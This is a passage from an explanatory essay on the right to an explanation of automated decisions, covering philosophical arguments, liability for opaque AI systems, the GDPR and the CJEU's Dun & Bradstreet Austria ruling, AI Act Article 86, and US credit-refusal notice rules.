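*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that the moral motives behind such a right call for something that is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. The objection is strongest against the causal half of Vredenburgh's right, because a large network may follow no rule short enough to put in a letter. But a lender can often use a readable model. Judging outcomes would help expose a system that treats soldiers badly as a group, but it wouldn't give an individual soldier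 anything to say about her own case.

Walmsley suggests that where nobody can explain a system's workings, people should at least be able to contest its outputs. He mentions US defendants who could not cross-examine the COMPAS system as they could a human witness. A right to challenge a refusal is valuable even to an applicant who doesn't know the reason for it, if someone then reviews her case from the beginning. But the reviewer will need reasons for the new decision, so contestability only postpones the demand for reasons.

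In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2023), David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that decision-makers owe people duties of *consideration*, which concern both what the decision-makers know and how they act on it, and that using opaque systems can violate these duties. On this view, explaining the system to the applicant is not enough. If a lender sent the soldier an accurate letter about her move, but nobody there had asked whether a military posting has any bearing on repayment, the lender would still have failed to consider her case properly.

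### Whether this holds machines to a higher standard

Human decision-makers often fall short of these demands too. Zerilli and colleagues argue that requiring more of an algorithm is a double standard, because we accept a judge's stated reasons without inspecting her brain. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues note that jurors don't even have to explain their verdicts, because the law relies on their deliberations to restrain their judgement.

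The objection succeeds against anyone who wants a complete account of every parameter, but it is much weaker against the theories discussed here. Vaassen points out that an unexplained decision can threaten a person's autonomy whether a human or a machine made it, so his demand applies equally to both. Coeckelbergh likewise thinks we should probably not ask more of people who use AI than of anyone else. If a loan officer working without a computer owes the soldier a reason, using one does not remove that obligation.

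Vaassen cites Günther and Kasirzadeh, who argue that the double standard would be justified. Scale is one reason for it, since a prejudiced officer may mistreat a few hundred applicants, while a single model can apply the same mistake to every applicant in the country. Developers can also test a model on thousands of altered cases and change it if they find a fault, which nobody can do with a judge. It seems reasonable to demand more inspection where inspection is easier and mistakes spread further.

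Uwe Peters, in *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons* (2022), denies that humans and machines are equally opaque. People who give reasons for a decision often then regulate their own thinking and behaviour to fit those reasons. Suppose an officer tells the soldier that she refused her application because of the missed payment. Even if that wasn't quite what moved her, she is now under some pressure to treat missed payments the same way in future, since colleagues and applicants can hold her to what she said. Giving the explanation therefore makes it a better guide to her later decisions. The explanation systems attached to AI models don't regulate the models in this way. Generating a sentence about missed payments doesn't change how a scoring model weighs them next time.

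People don't always live up to their stated reasons, so Peters's reply shows only that human explanations are *sometimes* more informative. But it identifies something valuable that a lender could provide, which is a commitment to act on its stated reasons. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, observe that a reason is typically broader than the decision it supports. "We refused you because you moved recently" suggests that the lender will treat other recent movers similarly. A letter can't make the model follow that reason, but the lender can commit itself by standing by its letters and changing the model when it departs from them.

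### Proving fault against an opaque system

Moral responsibility doesn't by itself get anyone compensated. A person who suffers harm usually has to prove a legal claim, and opacity can make that very difficult. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, examine the problem for cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. They describe three kinds of liability, which differ in what the victim has to prove. Suppose a cleaning robot in a shopping centre runs into someone and breaks her ankle:

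| Kind of liability | What she must generally prove | How opacity affects her claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Someone acted negligently or intentionally, and this caused the injury | She must find out what the developers or operators should have done differently |
| Product liability | The robot was defective when it went on the market, and the defect caused the injury | She must identify a defect in a model with no visibly broken part |
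| Strict liability | The risk for which the defendant is liable led to the injury | It matters less, because she doesn't have to prove misconduct |

An expert examining a conventional machine might find a worn brake, but with a learned model the expert may have to show that different training data or a different design would have prevented the collision. Data collectors, developers, manufacturers and operators may all have contributed, and each can blame the others. A European Commission expert group, which Fernández Llorca and colleagues quote, warned that examining how inputs led to a result may be "difficult, very time-consuming and expensive". These difficulties remain even if the defendant hands over its documentation, training data and logs. If the robot has kept learning since the accident, the expert may be testing a different model from the one that caused the injury.

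A good explanation could help with part of this. If the company has kept the robot's recordings and the original version of its model, an expert could replay the accident, changing one thing at a time. If the robot stops when the victim's coat is red but not when it is grey, the expert has found a cause. To prove negligence, the victim must still show that a careful developer would have tested the robot with grey coats, and the model contains no information about that.

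Legal scholars have therefore proposed changing what victims have to prove. A court could reverse the burden of proof, so that the company must show it was not at fault. It could also presume a defect or a causal link unless the company disproves it, or apply strict liability. These proposals shift the risk created by opacity from victims to the people who chose to build or use the system, which seems fairer because victims had no say in that choice. They may also encourage companies to keep better records.

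The European Union has partly taken this route. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link once the victim shows that it is likely. The new rules apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, so they would help the woman with the broken ankle but not the soldier. The soldier would have to bring a different kind of claim, perhaps for discrimination. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that victims face the same difficulties of proof in discrimination claims.

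## The legal right to an explanation of the logic involved

Before the soldier can decide whether she has a discrimination claim, she needs to know how the lender reached its decision. In the European Union, she can ask under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed how organisations handle personal data since May 2018. Lawyers argued for years about how much the lender must tell her.

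### The text of the GDPR

Article 15 lets people find out what data an organisation holds on them and what it does with the data. Under paragraph 1(h), they can ask about "the existence of automated decision-making". At least where Article 22 covers the decision, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and how significant the processing is for them, including its "envisaged consequences". Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information without being asked, around the time they obtain the data.

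Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

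Neither article contains the word "explanation". The legislators used it in recital 71, part of the preamble, where they wrote that people should have the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret the articles but don't create obligations of their own.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman began the argument in 2016, when they predicted that the GDPR would effectively create a "right to explanation" of algorithmic decisions. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in a 2017 article that no such right existed. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a specific decision, and argued that the GDPR requires only the first:

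1. Only recital 71 mentions an explanation of a decision, and recitals don't bind anyone.
2. Article 22 lists the minimum safeguards, and an explanation isn't among them. The European Parliament had proposed one during the negotiations, but it didn't survive.
3. Article 15 uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14. Organisations often have to provide that information before they have decided anything, so the words can't mean the reasons for a particular decision.
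4. The phrase "envisaged consequences" also looks forward rather than back.

In the same year, Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to contest the decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation were separate. Anyone who has the lender's formula and the refused applicant's three facts can work out that she scored 10 and why.

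In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), by contrast, Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that a right to explanation would help much even if it existed, because few people have the time or expertise to use one, and an individual can't see harm to a whole group. They put more hope in duties on organisations and regulators, such as assessing a system's risks before using it. For example, accurate letters to all the refused applicants from groups X and Y would not have revealed the gap between the groups. This is a reason not to rely on the right alone, but an explanation can still alert an applicant to a clerical error in her file.

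### Whose decision a credit score is

Companies seemed to have an easy way around the right, whatever it contained. Article 22 covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", and in consumer credit an agency often calculates the score while a bank makes the decision. The agency could say that it hadn't made the decision, and the bank could say that it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

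The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, closed this gap in December 2023. A German woman had failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave a lender a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the details secret. The court held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, according to an adviser's opinion in a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024). An agency whose scores lenders normally follow can therefore owe people an explanation directly.

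### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it hadn't already told her. It had told her only a score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling but declined to do so. It thought the agency had done its duty, although the agency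 had disclosed nothing more since the ruling.

CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which noticed that the agency's explanation was worse than vague, because it apparently didn't describe the actual decision. It suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had found that she couldn't afford €10 a month.

The Vienna court asked an expert what CK would need. His list included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also have to supply comparable cases, at least 25 according to Richard de la Tour, with the people's identities left in. This would have shown CK other people's credit assessments, so in 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires.

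### What the court decided

On 27 February 2025, the court ruled that a person can require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. Part of this phrase comes from the Czech and Polish versions of Article 15, which have words that translate as "procedure" and "principles" where the English text has "logic". The judges took the article to cover both.

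The judges argued mainly from purpose, reasoning that people can't properly use their right to contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it. They concluded that Article 15 contains a "genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. This contradicts the main conclusion of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi. The judges cited recital 71 only to interpret Article 15, which is binding.

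The word "actually" also makes faithfulness a legal requirement. The judges held that the agency must explain how it reached the result of the real assessment, and must explain any difference between that result and the one it had given CK. A lender has not explained the procedure it actually applied if it sends applicants a plausible story about its model, or reasons drawn from a surrogate where the surrogate's output differs from the model's.

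The expert had considered the formula indispensable, but the judges held that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. An organisation cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse. It must describe the procedure so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", which is a sensible reading but not part of that paragraph of the judgment.

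The judges also suggested a simpler answer for profiling like CK's, writing that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is very close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017, partly with the GDPR in mind. But the judges left the decision to the national court, so a lender can't assume that one counterfactual will always be enough.

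If an organisation thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, the court held, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion.

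This arrangement helps someone who suspects an explanation is false, because an official can compare it with the real calculation. It may not help her argue her case, since she might never see the details the official relied on. The Vienna court had raised this drawback. A law firm's comment, Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, also notes that the ruling leaves open when and how organisations should consult the authorities.

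### A letter that would comply

Suppose the lender decides on loans without any human involvement, and the refused applicant asks for the logic. An answer along these lines should satisfy the ruling:

> Our computer system refused your application. No member of staff took part in the decision. The system used three facts about you: you do not have a stable income, you missed a loan payment in March, and you moved house this year. It gave you a score of 10, and we lend to people who score 50 or more. A stable income raises the score. A missed payment and a recent move each lower it, and having both lowers it further. If you had not missed the payment, you would have scored 50 and we would have given you the loan. Even with the missed payment, we would have given you the loan if you had a stable income and had not moved recently, but neither of those two changes would have been enough alone.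 If any of these facts is wrong, you can tell us and we will correct it. You can also send us your comments, challenge the decision, and ask a member of staff to look at your application again.

The second paragraph identifies the data, and the third describes the principles. The fourth gives both counterfactuals so that she doesn't conclude she can't get a loan while the missed payment is on her record. The last paragraph gives her the means to contest the decision. The lender could add its formula, which is short enough for some applicants to follow, but giving the formula alone would be riskier because many people couldn't use it.

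A lender with a large neural network could find the counterfactuals by running the network on altered applications. The third paragraph would be much harder to write, because the lender might not know a simple principle that the network follows. It could describe how the score changes across thousands of test cases, provided it checked that the description held for the applicant. It could instead switch to a readable model, which the ruling gives it a reason to do.

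The letter would not tell the applicant why the lender thinks a recent move should make a missed payment count for more, and the ruling doesn't seem to require it to. The ruling entitles her to know the principles the lender applied, but not the lender's justification for them. She would need that justification, which Vredenburgh's right to explanation includes, to argue that the rule is a bad one.

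### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right also excludes many decisions in which a person takes part. If a loan officer reads the lender's score, looks at the applicant's payslips and then refuses the loan, the lender can argue that the decision wasn't solely automated. The *SCHUFA* ruling weakens that argument if the officer nearly always follows the score, but not if she exercises real judgement.

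Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a fully automated refusal remains mainly a matter for the GDPR.

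In an answer under Article 86, the lender could tell the applicant that the system gave her a score of 10, that the officer saw this score before reading the application, and that the officer refused her because of the missed payment and the lack of a stable income. The lender wouldn't have to describe how the system combined the three facts. Compared with the GDPR letter, this answer would give her more information about how the lender's staff used the model and less about the model itself.

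If the officer has never overruled a score below 30, the system's role is much larger than "advisory" suggests, and an honest explanation would have to reflect that. But Article 86 doesn't specify how much detail organisations must give about the system's role, so a lender could be tempted to write only that the system "supported" the decision.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

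Since the 1970s, the United States has required creditors to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor that turns down an applicant must send an *adverse action notice*, which either gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant that she can ask for them. This applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons and doesn't allow uninformative ones, such as that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

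Under the official commentary on the regulation, the creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, according to the commentary. The refused applicant's notice could therefore consist of three phrases about her payment record, length of residence and employment. She wouldn't learn from it that a missed payment counts for more after a move, or what would have got her the loan.

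The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The creditor can compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with all applicants. In the lender's model, two kinds of applicant score exactly 50. If they are equally common, comparing her with each kind and averaging the Shapley shares gives −20 for the missed payment, −15 for the recent move and −5 for income. The shares against all eight kinds of applicant were −17.5, −12.5 and −5. The order is the same, so her notice would not change. With other models, the choice of comparison can change the main reason, as it often did in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation.

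The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that oversees consumer lending, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it warned that a creditor can't use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a creditor must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In 2023 it warned creditors not to pick the nearest phrase from its sample form when the real reason was something else. If a lender cut someone's credit because of what she had bought, giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague.

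### Logic, reasons and someone to answer

The three sets of rules ask for different things:

| | GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act Article 86 | US credit notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A fully automated decision with significant effects | A decision based on a listed high-risk system's output | Any refusal of credit |
| Logic | The procedure and principles actually applied | Only the system's role in the procedure | Not required |
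| Reasons | Enough for the person to understand and contest the result | The main elements of the decision | The specific principal reasons |
| Responsible party | The organisation must usually provide a human to review the decision | The organisation using the system must explain it | The notice identifies the creditor and the agency that supervises it |

Of the three, the GDPR comes closest to requiring an explanation of a decision's logic, and only the GDPR gives the applicant a right to have a human review her case. But the reviewer need not be the person who chose the model, the training data or the threshold. All three give the applicant an organisation to complain to, but none requires the organisation to show that its reasons were good. She has to rely on other law for that, such as discrimination law.

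The US and EU rules also treat credit agencies differently. If a US lender relied on an agency's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency and tell the applicant that the agency did not make the decision. Under the *SCHUFA* ruling, an EU agency that calculates a score may legally have made the decision itself. An applicant there can ask the people who built the scoring model, who are more likely to know how it works.

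### The position in December 2026

The right in Article 15 and the protections in Article 22 are still in force as the CJEU interpreted them. The CJEU doesn't decide national disputes, so CK's case went back to the court in Vienna. National courts must settle whether a counterfactual is enough and how much a trade secret can justify withholding. Less than two weeks after the ruling, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade association for financial services firms about what it meant for credit scoring.

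Both articles may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two laws, each known as a Digital Omnibus, to simplify the EU's digital rules. One would amend the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under the amendment Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments also resisted. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a Council of the EU note on their draft compromise from April, shows that the compromise would keep the prohibition but make one of its exceptions easier to use. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A lender could then more easily defend automating its refusals, but it would still have to explain them.

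The proposed limits on access requests could matter more to someone seeking an explanation. The Commission wanted organisations to be able to refuse people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. But people often want an explanation for other purposes. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights as workers (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). A rejected applicant who requests access to look for evidence of discrimination could be refused on the same ground. The governments' draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), focuses instead on requests where the organisation can demonstrate an abusive intention, for example because the person offered to withdraw the request in return for some benefit.

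None of this is law yet. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February. The two sides can negotiate a final text only after that.

Parliament approved the other omnibus, which amends the AI Act, in June, and according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the governments adopted it on 29 June. Article 86 had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission's proposal postponed the main duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest, but did not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. On that timetable, the right to an explanation already applies even though the rule that classifies a system as high-risk does not. A lender could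 therefore dispute whether Article 86 binds it yet, and for now an applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

In the United States, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 as part of a general move away from regulating through guidance. Its circulars on AI are also guidance, so creditors can't count on them to last. But the circulars only interpreted the duty to give specific reasons, which comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. Withdrawing a circular neither removes that duty nor exempts a creditor whose model is too complex to explain.
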